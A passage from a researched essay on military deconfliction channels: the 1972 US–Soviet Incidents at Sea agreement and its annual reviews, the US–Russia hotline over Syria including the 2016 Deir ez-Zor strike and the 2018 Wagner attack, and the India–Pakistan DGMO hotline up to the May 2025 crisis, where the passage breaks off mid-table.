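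A full file follows within fifteen working days. It contains a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart, and a record of the signals each ship sent and whether the other acknowledged them. According to the instructions, clear video is "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation". Images should include part of the photographer's own ship in the foreground to give a sense of distance, and close-ups taken for intelligence are of limited value. The film must show a gun moving to prove that it was tracking a ship. American units have to prepare the same kind of report when the Russians accuse them.

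These files go to an annual meeting of the two navies, which the two countries take turns hosting. Vice Admiral John Philip Weinel, who led the American side at the first meeting in Washington in May 1973, ordered his officers to show no interest in Soviet secrets, to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right, and above all to be "absolutely, completely honest" with them. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how he then broke his own order. An airline had failed to transfer the Soviet delegation's luggage in New York. When his counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was, Weinel answered that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people what an honest man Weinel was. The false confession was believable because it matched what a Soviet admiral expected, and an American had no obvious reason to make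 it up.

The meetings also produced admissions of fault. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that a Soviet pilot had violated the agreement and say that the pilot would be punished. Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, attributes this candour largely to the lack of publicity. Before 1972, *Pravda* and American newspapers had often carried accusations about incidents at sea. Afterwards, US Navy headquarters stamped the papers it took to the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", which kept them from almost everyone except the Soviets. An admiral could therefore admit a fault without seeing it reported in the press, and he had little to gain from denying it if the Americans had film.

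The agreement named no distances, so the officers also had to work out at these meetings what "well clear" or "caution" meant in practice. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He said the Americans had also changed their procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters closed in on Soviet bombers.

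### The meetings after Afghanistan

In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the landing ship USS *Harlan County* went to the Barents Sea to watch a Soviet anti-submarine exercise. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Defence officials had already considered delaying it or moving it to a neutral city because of the invasion.

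*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, persuaded the Americans not to postpone the review. He argued that Moscow might call a postponement a breach and insist on renegotiating the whole agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish outings. This offended the Soviet hosts, who repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

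The meetings continued in this reduced form, though the talks themselves stayed cordial. Soviet officers who came to the United States in 1979 toured New York and Newport, while those who came in 1981 saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in suburban Virginia.

The agreement faced a harder test after 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near the island of Sakhalin. Soviet ships then obstructed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage, and the United States protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summarized the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets did stop. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who attended the review in May 1984, found the Soviet officers unusually open about what their ships had done.

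The Soviet Navy was frank about how its ships had manoeuvred, but the Soviet government hid evidence about why the 269 people on the airliner had died. Soviet searchers had secretly recovered the plane's flight recorders, and Moscow did not admit this until 1992.

In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, put off that year's review of the agreement from May to November. Winkler treats this delay as the one notable interruption in a period when the two countries had suspended all their other military contacts.

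### How much credit the agreement deserves

The most precise figure for the agreement's effect is a fall in incidents from a hundred a year to forty within two years. Pedrozo takes it from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. It is hard to reconcile with the chronology in Winkler's history, which HistoryNet describes as covering hundreds of incidents in 38 pages. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of the later edition, puts the number of hostile encounters at about 250. At a hundred a year, incidents would have reached that total in less than three years. The annual figure probably includes many minor breaches that Winkler left out, so it is better evidence that incidents fell than of how much they fell.

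The early fall in incidents is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because détente would have produced some of it anyway. Nixon and Brezhnev both wanted calm in 1972, and either could have ordered his navy to behave without signing anything. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, also lists the Vietnam War among the reasons the fleets had been so close together. American forces left that war in 1973.

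The 1980s are more informative because incidents did not return to their old level even though détente had collapsed and the United States was building up its fleet. In 1985 Lehman said the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early ...". He had little reason to flatter the Soviet navy, since he was one of the Reagan administration's leading advocates of a larger American navy to confront it.

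Changes in the Soviet fleet may explain part of this. By 1980 the Soviet Navy was focused on guarding its missile submarines near home, which probably meant fewer meetings in distant seas. Captains who were inexperienced in 1971 had also gained ten years of practice. But the fleets still met at close quarters. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them.

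The best evidence that the agreement worked is that particular practices stopped after one side complained. Détente can't easily explain this, since some of them stopped in the early 1980s, after détente had ended. But nearly all the witnesses are American officers, many of whom helped run the agreement and were proud of it. McKinney (2019), reviewing *Incidents at Sea*, points out that Winkler interviewed almost everyone who mattered on the American side but used almost no Russian sources. A Soviet account might add American violations that the US Navy never thought worth recording. On the existing evidence, the agreement seems to deserve a good share of the credit for keeping incidents low after 1979, and a smaller, quite uncertain share for the first drop.

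### The Black Sea, 1986 to 1989

The agreement applied only on the high seas, and in the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union began to quarrel over waters closer to shore. International law gives ships a right of innocent passage, which allows them to cross another country's territorial sea peacefully and without stopping. The United States held that this right covered warships off the Crimean coast, and the Soviet Union disagreed. In 1979 the Carter administration had started a programme of sailing through disputed waters to preserve such rights.

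In 1986 the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* made the passage. Soviet warships warned them as they approached Sevastopol and the Soviet foreign ministry protested, but no ships collided, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). When the two ships returned on 12 February 1988, Soviet warships rammed both, and a frigate ran along *Yorktown*'s port side to push the cruiser out.

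No exchange of signals could have prevented the collision, because each captain already knew what the other was doing and why. The Soviet Navy meant to hit the American ships and wanted Washington to know it was deliberate. It was also a fairly restrained way to enforce a claim, since neither side fired.

Even so, the annual review that summer was useful. A Soviet admiral complained that the American passages were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. An American official probably would not have agreed at a press conference.

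The dispute ended in September 1989, when the two governments issued a joint statement at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on the rules of innocent passage. The Soviet Union accepted that warships had this right. According to McKinney, the United States acknowledged in return that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right so provocatively. By then the two militaries had also signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, modelled on the naval one. It took effect in 1990 and covered some dangers on land and in territorial waters, such as accidental entry into the other side's territory and careless use of lasers.

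### Copies, and the agreement today

Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Japan and South Korea have their own agreements with Russia. Analysts have since proposed a version for incidents between autonomous military systems.

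Navies around the Pacific copied less of the agreement. In 1994 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular gathering of their commanders, considered a region-wide incidents agreement but decided it had too many drawbacks, and kept only the idea of shared signals. A working group introduced a set of signals in 2000, which became the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Representatives of 21 navies endorsed the code at Qingdao, China, in April 2014, four months after the cruiser USS *Cowpens* swerved to avoid a Chinese warship in the South China Sea.

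The code is voluntary, and officers quoted in gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* called it little more than a manual of the rules of the road. It gives two captains a common language when they meet, but it does not provide for a yearly private meeting like the one at which the American and Soviet navies each had to answer for their crews. The United States and China have held separate maritime safety talks under a 1998 agreement. The code also does not address territorial disputes, so a Chinese captain who believes that a foreign warship has no right to be where it is can send all the right signals and still block its way.

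Recent Russian behaviour under the original agreement has been similar. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In February 2017 another flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. Winkler called the 2016 incidents "rare hiccups" in a 44-year record. Moss took them more seriously, because American commanders must defend their ships against hostile intent and cannot easily tell when a fast, low pass shows it.

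Moss suggested that the United States should reconsider fixed distances, at least for aircraft. Russian officials were still asking for them in 2016. The American objections of 1972 have weakened because modern sensors reduce the need to spy from close by and radar makes distances easy to measure. A fixed distance would also make it harder to dispute whether a violation occurred, though it might do little to restrain a pilot whose government wants him to frighten a ship's crew.

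The two navies held a review in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, though some earlier meetings had been several years apart. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. The agreement survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Winkler described it as still in place at the end of 2023. He mentioned no recent meeting, and it is uncertain whether the annual consultations continue.

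## The US–Russia deconfliction line over Syria

The 1972 agreement governed crews who met at sea. From 2015, American and Russian pilots were both bombing targets in Syria, for largely opposed reasons, and their commanders needed to speak every day.

An American-led coalition began attacking the Islamic State, a jihadist group, in Syria in September 2014. Russia joined the war a year later to save the government of Bashar al-Assad, which the United States wanted replaced. The Americans distrusted Russian explanations from the start. Ash Carter, the US defence secretary, later said that his Russian counterpart had misled him. Carter said the Russians had promised to fight the Islamic State and help move Assad aside, but "they didn't do either of those things" (quoted in *Collision Avoidance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Weiss and Ng, 2019).

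The two defence ministries nevertheless signed a memorandum on air safety on 20 October 2015. It required crews to behave professionally, named the radio frequencies they should use, and set up a telephone line on the ground and a working group to settle problems. Ferdinando (2015) reports in *US, Russia sign memorandum on air safety in Syria* that it did not create zones of cooperation or provide for sharing intelligence or targets. According to The Washington Times (2015), the Pentagon's spokesman said the Kremlin had insisted on keeping the text secret. The Russian ministry described the memorandum in general terms, and said that it covered drones and that the Americans had promised to pass the rules on to their coalition partners.

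### A call from Al Udeid

The line connected the coalition's air operations centre at Al Udeid air base in Qatar with the Russian headquarters at Khmeimim air base in western Syria. Reuters reporters who visited the American end in August 2017 met two native Russian-speaking linguists who spoke to the Russians on behalf of American commanders. Officials told the reporters that the line carried 10 to 12 calls a day, according to VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*. By October, as both sides closed in on the last Islamic State strongholds, it carried 15 to 20.

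Some calls were scheduled. Major General David Nahom told The Washington Times (2017) that on others, the Russians would announce a strike and ask, "do you have any friendlies on the ground there?" Protothema's *How one phone line keeps US & Russia from fighting in Syria* (2017) describes a similar station, where linguists put the call on a speaker and translated a senior officer's messages to the Russians. One linguist compared it to talking to a "distant cousin".

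The officers shared enough information to keep their aircraft apart in location and altitude and to avoid bombing each other's forces. The Americans withheld their reasons for striking and what they knew about their targets, partly because Congress had banned military cooperation with Russia after the annexation of Crimea and partly because they did not want to help Assad. In October 2015, Putin complained that Washington had not answered when he asked where the terrorists were or where Russia shouldn't bomb. The complaint was fair, since the Americans meant to share little, but fully answering the second question would have required giving Russia the locations of the rebels they supported.

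More senior officers had their own channels. After Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in November 2015, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, contacted his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, and told him that the United States would defend itself if it had to. The two kept talking in later years, and both sides agreed to keep what they discussed private.

### Two strikes in 2016

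In June 2016 Russian aircraft dropped cluster munitions on al-Tanf, a desert garrison near the Jordanian and Iraqi borders where the coalition trained rebels. American officers immediately used the line to ask the Russians to stop. Ninety minutes later Russian aircraft struck again, and their pilots ignored calls on the emergency frequencies the two sides had agreed on.

Three months later, the Russians needed the coalition to stop an attack. On 17 September, five days into a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had arranged, coalition aircraft bombed what planners believed were Islamic State positions near the city of Deir ez-Zor. The men there were probably Syrian government troops. Two days earlier, analysts had wrongly identified a vehicle as belonging to the Islamic State, and this influenced how they interpreted everything they saw afterwards. One analyst wrote in a chat room that the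 fighters could not be Islamic State, but nobody passed his warning to the officers in charge.

Because the coalition had rarely worked in that area, it telephoned the Russians beforehand, using the line to announce a strike for the first time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces* reports that the caller said the target was nine kilometres south of the airfield, when it was actually nine kilometres south of the city. The Russians raised no objection.

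The bombing began at 13:55. A Russian officer called to say that it was hitting Syrian forces, but he asked for his usual American contact, who was on the other side of the base, and would not give the message to the colonel who had answered. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the delay at 27 minutes in its summary of the official inquiry, *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016). KRCU (2016) reported that the bombing stopped at 14:56, four minutes after the message got through. These times imply that the Russian officer first called at about 14:25, half an hour into the attack.

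Air Force Times (2016) reported that 15 of the 37 strikes took place while he waited. Investigators could confirm at least 15 deaths from aerial images, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted 83.

The Russian officer apparently trusted one particular American more than whoever else might answer the line. Because the line connected two fixed endpoints, his caution added little security, and people died as a result. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the inquiry, recommended giving urgent safety messages to whoever answers. The coalition had already changed its practice by the time Coe reported his findings, according to Pellerin in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*.

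The Americans believed the message once it arrived, although it came from a government with an obvious interest in protecting Assad's army. They had little to lose, because a false message would only delay an attack on a camp that the coalition could bomb again the next day, whereas ignoring a true one would kill more people it had not meant to attack. The recipient of a request to stop can often comply before checking the claim, at little risk.

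Assad called the attack deliberate, saying, "You don't commit a mistake for more than one hour." A critic republished in World Beyond War's *US strikes on Syrian troops* suspected that the Americans had misled the Russians on purpose, and quoted Coe's admission that an accurate location would have prompted a warning. In other accounts Coe was less sure of this. Error is the more convincing explanation, because planners who wanted to bomb Syrian troops had no need to call Russian officers first. As Coe pointed out in *Human Error Blamed in Deadly US Strike on Syrian Troops* (2016), the advance call gave the Russians a chance to call back and stop the attack. Two days after the attack, the Syrian army declared the ceasefire over.

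### Two suspensions in 2017

On 7 April 2017 American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in response to a chemical attack that had killed more than 80 people. Russia's foreign ministry announced it was suspending the memorandum, according to TASS's *Moscow suspends US-Russian memorandum on flight safety over Syria*. The defence ministry summoned the American attaché and handed him written notice that the suspension would start at midnight.

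That same Friday, American officials said that conversations had continued since the missile strike. They had asked the Russians whether the talks would go on, and the Russians had said yes, according to VOA's *US Officials*. This was weak evidence that contact would survive the suspension, which had not yet begun. But on the following Monday The Washington Times (2017) reported that American and Russian air commanders were still in close contact. Two days later, Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Moscow was willing to put the arrangement "back into force" if Washington confirmed that it was fighting the Islamic State and not Assad, although Russian officers seem never to have stopped taking part in it.

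The Pentagon helped by no longer discussing the line in public. For a year and a half it had praised the line and issued a news release after each video conference with the Russians, but now it refused to say whether the two sides were still using it. *US No Longer Talking About Deconfliction Communications With Russia*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted a coalition spokesman as saying that public discussion of the line "was not a productive thing to do". Moscow might have felt obliged to stop using the line if the Americans had kept announcing the calls. On 6 May Dunford and Gerasimov confirmed that they were ready to resume the memorandum in full, according to TASS.

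The second suspension followed a more dangerous incident. At about 4:30 p.m. on 18 June, forces loyal to Assad attacked Ja'Din, a town south of Tabqa. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), an alliance of Kurdish and Arab fighters whom the United States armed and advised, held the town. Coalition aircraft flew low to scare off the attackers, and officers phoned the Russians to ask for a halt to the attack. At 6:43 p.m. a Syrian Su-22 dropped bombs near SDF fighters, and an American jet immediately shot it down, according to CENTCOM's *Coalition Defends Partner Forces from Syrian Fighter Jet Attack* (2017). Two Russian fighters were watching from above, and an American stealth fighter was flying above them.

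Russia's defence ministry said the Pentagon had failed to use the line before the shootdown, and suspended the line again. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the Americans described a call about the ground attack, and the Russians may have meant that they got no warning that the Americans were about to fire on an aircraft, which the Americans did not claim to have given. The ministry also threatened to track any coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as a target. The Americans moved some of their aircraft, and Australia briefly stopped its strikes in Syria.

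Dunford said the next day that the line had been in use "over the last few hours", but he also spoke of working to restore it, according to RFE/RL's *Pentagon Seeks To Cool Tensions With Russia After Clash Over Jet Downing*. According to Russia Matters' *Russia in Syria Monitor, June 13-20, 2017* (2017), a Pentagon spokesman said on 20 June that, "public statements aside", the Russians had done nothing that worried the Americans. By 23 June, a coalition spokesman had strongly hinted that Russia had used the suspended line to give notice of six cruise missiles it had fired into Syria from the Mediterranean, according to the Washington Examiner's *US says it's still talking to Russia over the Syria deconfliction hotline* (2017).

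Weiss and Ng conclude that Russia never shut the line, despite announcing its suspension several times. Moscow needed to show Damascus and the Russian public that it was angry, and the announcements did this at little risk. Shutting the line would have endangered Russian pilots too.

### "Talk or fight"

In the summer of 2017, Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the commander of Russian forces in Syria, telephoned Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition commander. He said the Americans must leave al-Tanf within 48 hours or Russian forces would attack them. Townsend answered, "Are we going to talk or are we going to fight?" He said that if they were going to fight, he would end the call and tell his commander at al-Tanf to prepare his defences. Zarudnitsky said he preferred to talk, and no attack came.

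Colonel Robert Hamilton, a US Army specialist on Russia, tells this story in *The Weirdest War* (2022), an account of his service published by the Stanley Center, an American foundation. The army sent him because of the call, but he arrived a few weeks after it and did not witness it himself.

Zarudnitsky had called at night without warning, and the only interpreter available to Townsend was a young airman on duty at Al Udeid, who had to interpret by phone. Townsend decided he needed a separate cell for ground operations in his own headquarters. With an interpreter in the room, he could mute the call, ask what a phrase implied, and read the interpreter's face. Deconflicting ground operations was also different from deconflicting flights. Aircraft move fast, but both militaries could see most of them on radar, and only about four air forces were flying over Syria. On the ground, militias,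 rebel groups and jihadists shifted loyalties, and nobody had a complete picture of who was where.

Hamilton ran the new cell with four interpreters and advised American generals on what the Russians were doing. He saw Russia as a competitor rather than a partner. A year earlier, while serving with the American delegation at the Syria ceasefire talks in Geneva, he had heard colleagues wonder why the Russians kept lying to them. He answered that the Russians were trying to win the war, while the Americans were trying to end it.

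### Strikes in front of the SDF

At the time, the two sides used the Euphrates as a rough dividing line, with Russian and Syrian government forces to the west and the Americans and the SDF to the east. Colonel General Sergei Surovikin, who had succeeded Zarudnitsky, told Townsend that to take Deir ez-Zor he needed an exclusive zone across the river, 130 kilometres wide and 30 deep. He added that Russian special forces were already there and warned the Americans to keep out. Townsend acknowledged the operation but ignored the request.

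When the SDF advanced down the east bank in September, the Russians first sent maps and messages demanding that it withdraw. Then they began what the Americans called "dirt strikes", firing shells and missiles to land just in front of the advancing fighters, sometimes close enough to wound them. The Russian headquarters would call or e-mail beforehand to say it believed the Islamic State was in the area. The Americans would reply that the SDF and American advisers were there and ask the Russians to cancel, but the strike usually went ahead.

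In these exchanges the Russians gave advance notice, as the memorandum intended, but with a false reason. The notice was useful because the Americans learned where shells were about to land. But the Russians also learned from the Americans' answer the location of the SDF, which they were firing to stop.

In public, the Pentagon called such strikes "accidental targeting", which gave Moscow an easy way out, much as Ben Wallace did over the Black Sea in 2022. In September 2017, Russian aircraft attacked a known position of the SDF and its coalition advisers, and calls on the line failed to stop them. The Americans then warned Russia privately that any strike on the SDF might mean direct combat between the two countries. Dunford and Gerasimov afterwards agreed to leave the matter to their regional commanders.

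In mid-September the two sides met in person at the Jordanian army's headquarters in Amman. The night before, Russian and Syrian government troops crossed the Euphrates just south of Deir ez-Zor so that they would be east of the river when the talks began. The Americans accepted the troops' presence there but confined them to a few square kilometres along the bank.

At a second round of talks some weeks later, the delegations extended the dividing line along the river to the Iraqi border and let each side fly across it with prior notice. The Russians asked the American interpreters to produce the Russian text. The next morning, the Russians were visibly hungover and barely looked at the text before accepting it. By contrast, the officers who set up the Moscow–Washington hotline had insisted that each side write in its own language.

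The draft then went to both capitals, and neither approved it while Hamilton was there. Lawyers in Washington objected to a few words, and the Russian headquarters never mentioned the agreement again. Hamilton wrote in his account for the Stanley Center that both sides still generally respected it as they fought their way to the border. Even without a signed agreement, each had an interest in knowing where the other would stop.

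In late 2017, coalition officers counted Russian and Syrian aircraft crossing the agreed boundary at the Euphrates into the coalition's side six to eight times a day, on about a tenth of their flights. A Russian attack aircraft nearly hit an American F-22 that was intercepting it. A coalition spokesman said his pilots found it hard to tell whether the Russians were "deliberately testing or baiting us" or making honest mistakes.

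### February 2018

On the evening of 7 February 2018, about 500 fighters allied with Assad attacked a base in Deir ez-Zor province where about 40 Americans were serving with the SDF. Many were Russians from the Wagner Group, a private military company. The attackers had come from the small area that the Amman talks had left to the Russian side.

Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, the American air commander, said in CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018) that his staff had watched the attacking force gather for a week and had reminded the Russians over the line that coalition troops were there. When the shelling began, American officers spent 15 minutes on the telephone urging the Russians to stop it, according to Gibbons-Neff's *The February Battle between Russian Mercenaries and U.S. Commandos in Syria*. The Russian headquarters said it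 knew nothing about the attack. American aircraft and artillery then struck the attackers for more than three hours and killed 200 to 300 of them, according to New York Times reporting that The Independent republished; no Americans were hurt.

Two weeks later a Pentagon spokeswoman said the Russians had told her colleagues that "there were no Russians involved" (transcript, NDU Press, 2018). This was false, but it is less clear whether the officers who said it knew that. Wagner may have served the Russian state under a chain of command that gave Moscow deniability. American intelligence reportedly heard Yevgeny Prigozhin, who controlled the company, say that a Russian minister had approved the attack. Alternatively, Prigozhin, who had a contract for a share of Syrian oil and gas, may have acted without the army, which resented him and was happy to disown his men. Weiss and Ng think there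 is not enough public evidence to tell which is true. However, *Russia's Intervention in Syria* (Hamilton, Miller and Stein, 2020) reports that the Russian headquarters at one point asked the Americans to call off their strikes, which suggests that its officers had some connection to the attackers.

The American commanders did not have to decide whether the denial was true. Once the Russians had said the attackers were not theirs, the Americans could fire without attacking anyone Moscow had acknowledged. The denial also gave Moscow a reason not to retaliate. A lie on the line may therefore have helped prevent a wider clash, but it was disastrous for the men in the column, most of whom might have lived if the Russian officers had admitted who they were and ordered them back instead of disowning them.

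### What the two sides believed

American officers took Russian statements about aircraft seriously because they could check them on radar within seconds. They gave much less weight to statements about forces on the ground. Townsend could not quickly check Surovikin's claim that his special forces were across the river, and he treated it as a bargaining move.

A red line, a promise to fight if the other side does a particular thing, cannot be checked in advance. The Americans made theirs believable through actions outside the deconfliction channel. In early September 2018 the Russians gave notice that they and the Syrian army planned to attack militants inside the protected zone, which extended 55 kilometres from the al-Tanf garrison. Within days American marines held live-fire exercises there, and the attack did not happen. Hamilton thinks the Russian military will probe such limits but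 stops when it meets one that the United States clearly has an interest in defending. The Wagner attack does not fit this view well, unless the warnings reached a headquarters that could not, or would not, pass them on.

Neither side put much trust in the other's stated aims. Russian officers called the Americans partners against the Islamic State while obstructing the SDF's campaign against it. The Americans said they were at al-Tanf only to fight the Islamic State, but some rebels used the protected zone as a refuge from which to attack government forces. One American official admitted that Damascus "probably sees us as duplicitous and liars". The surviving accounts are nearly all American, and Russian accounts might include many more complaints about American duplicity.

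The line also gave the Russians a reason to create the danger it was meant to reduce. Weiss and Ng found that Russian commanders often took risks to force the Americans into a call, a meeting or a change to the dividing lines. Crossing the Euphrates on the eve of the Amman talks was one example. A party that wants recognition as an equal may value the conversation itself, and it will cause more near misses if the other side talks only after they happen.

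American and Russian forces never fought an acknowledged battle in Syria, and the line probably helped prevent one. Both governments also wanted to avoid a battle and could watch each other on radar. The clearest evidence that the line helped is the Deir ez-Zor strike, which would have gone on longer without the Russian call.

### Israel's line and the Il-20

Israel set up its own arrangement with Russia in 2015 so that it could keep bombing Iranian forces and weapons in Syria without hitting Russians. An early warning would protect Russian aircraft, but Russia might pass it to the Syrians, who could then move the target or prepare their air defences. Israel therefore had reason to give accurate warnings, but very late.

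On 17 September 2018 Israeli jets struck near Latakia, close to Khmeimim. Syrian air defence crews fired at the jets but shot down a Russian Il-20 surveillance aircraft, killing all 15 people aboard. The Russian defence ministry said that Israel had given less than a minute's notice and the wrong location, and that Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as cover. Israel denied this and blamed reckless Syrian fire, saying its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians fired.

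The dispute over Israel's notice is hard to settle from outside, but even a perfect notice would have gone to Russian officers, not the Syrian missile crew. The Russians would still have had to move the Il-20 or restrain the Syrians in time to save it. The Americans had a similar problem in June 2017, when they called the Russians about Syrian troops whom the Russians could not or would not stop. Russia responded to the loss of the Il-20 by sending Syria S-300 air defence missiles, but kept its arrangement with Israel.

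### The UN's list of hospitals

The United Nations used the word "deconfliction" for a different system. From 2014 its humanitarian office collected the coordinates of hospitals, clinics and other relief sites, and gave them to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition so that their air forces would not bomb the sites. Relief groups chose whether to take part. Some Syrian doctors refused because they feared giving Russia, Assad's ally, a list of targets.

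Attacks on listed sites continued, and in 2019 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a board of inquiry, which examined seven incidents in north-western Syria. In a summary released in April 2020, the board found it highly probable that the Syrian government "and/or its allies" had carried out several of them, but it did not name Russia. It found that armed opposition groups had probably carried out one attack, on a Palestinian refugee camp. Russian diplomats had argued that some of the coordinates were wrong and that fighters were using some of the buildings. In June 2020 Russia stopped taking part in the arrangement.

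A strike on a listed hospital does not prove that the attacker used the list to find it, since a large hospital is hard to hide from drones. But the list could not protect a hospital from a government that wanted to hit it. When the Americans told the Russians where US troops were, they were also telling them where American aircraft would respond to an attack. The hospitals' coordinates were just as accurate and easy to check, but nobody threatened to defend the hospitals with comparable force, and the attackers risked only a cautious report months later.

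### After Assad

American and Russian troops kept obstructing each other after the Islamic State lost its territory. By August 2020 they were routinely disrupting each other's patrols in north-eastern Syria as they competed for control of the main roads, according to analyst John Dunford's *Northeast Syria Patrol Routes Map* (2020).

The line lost most of its purpose after Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024. Russia pulled back towards its coastal bases, which left far fewer places where the two air forces might meet. On 19 December American aircraft killed an Islamic State leader in Deir ez-Zor province, in an area that Central Command said the Syrian government and the Russians had formerly controlled. The United States began closing its bases in Syria in 2025, and its troops left al-Tanf in February 2026. Public statements do not make clear whether anyone still answers the line.

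## Military hotlines between India and Pakistan and between the United States and China

Russia twice announced that it was suspending its line with the United States over Syria, but kept using it. China has tended to negotiate military lines with the United States and then not answer calls on them. India and Pakistan speak on a military line every week, although they have fought each other much more recently than the United States and China have.

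### A call every Tuesday

The Indian and Pakistani armies each have a director-general of military operations, or DGMO, who plans operations and briefs the army chief. A hotline has linked the two offices since shortly after the 1971 war. It is open around the clock, and the officers have a regular call on Tuesdays at 10 a.m., according to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*. If Tuesday is a public holiday in either country, they speak on Wednesday. They usually discuss activity along the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir.

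The Tuesday calls continued through the Kargil war of 1999, which began after Pakistani troops secretly occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control. V. P. Malik, the Indian army chief at the time, recalled in his memoir that the Pakistani officers began with "feigned ignorance" of the intrusion, then spoke of defusing the situation once India started using its air force (cited in Sethi, 2024, *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*). Although the Indians knew the original story was false, the change in it suggested to them that the Pakistani army was looking for a way out. When Pakistan agreed to withdraw, the two offices used the hotline to coordinate the retreat.

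The DGMOs then met in person at Attari, on the Indian side of the border. The Indian officer laid out captured Pakistani maps marked with unit boundaries. His counterpart, Tauqir Zia, cursed the "ahmak", or fool, who had marked them. Zia also asked about missing men, and the Indians told him they had buried the Pakistani dead with military honours.

When an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani territory in bad weather on 23 October 2011, the two sides used the line to deal with the incident. The DGMOs also used it to arrange or renew ceasefires in Kashmir, including one in 2021 that lasted until May 2025. Local commanders have their own lines, which they used after the 2005 earthquake to open crossing points for relief and in 2014 to return an Indian border guard whom a river had swept into Pakistan.

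The civilian lines have a poorer record. The two prime ministers have had one since 1989, and India's Atal Bihari Vajpayee used it early in the Kargil war. But in the 2019 crisis, Imran Khan sent word through diplomats that he wanted to talk to Narendra Modi. After the 2008 Mumbai attacks, a hoax caller posing as an Indian leader got through to Pakistan's leadership, which Sethi attributes partly to the lack of predictable procedures. Impersonation would be much harder on the military line because its two officers speak every Tuesday.

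### 7 to 10 May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and early on 7 May it struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure. India gave no warning on the hotline, although the regular weekly call had been due the previous morning. S. Jaishankar, the Indian foreign minister, told a parliamentary committee that India's director general of military operations (DGMO) informed Pakistan only after the strikes, according to The Week's *Op Sindoor halted only after DGMO talks at Pak's request* (2025).

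The Indian DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, told reporters four days later that he had tried in that message to explain why India felt compelled to strike. He said the Pakistanis had "brusquely turned down" the approach and told him to expect a severe response (The Free Press Journal's *'Did Attempt To Communicate In Immediate Wake Of Operation Sindoor'* (2025)). India was also saying in public that it had avoided military targets, which was true. The Pakistani officers may well have believed that India had finished, but they still wanted to retaliate, and an honest message about limited aims could not dissuade them.

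Pakistan responded with a wave of drones on each of the nights of 7 and 8 May. Its military publicly denied both attacks. Many Pakistanis therefore saw India's counterstrikes as fresh aggression, according to *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center. No published account reports that the DGMOs talked during those two days. An Indian source quoted by Magzter said that New Delhi was open to a call from the Pakistani DGMO but that none came. Pakistan's foreign minister said the two national security advisers were in contact, but the Pakistani military said they had not spoken directly.

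On the evening of 9 May, Vice President JD Vance called Modi to warn him of a large Pakistani attack. That night Pakistan launched missiles as well as drones, and India struck at least eleven military sites. A man living near the Nur Khan air base, in the same city as Pakistan's army headquarters, heard the first explosion at 2:09 a.m., according to the Reuters report *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink with U.S.-brokered ceasefire*, published in The Star (2025).

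The table covers the rest of 10 May in Indian time, half an hour ahead of Pakistan's. Most of the hotline times come from a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament, so Pakistani records might differ.

| Indian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 a.m. | News breaks that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons |
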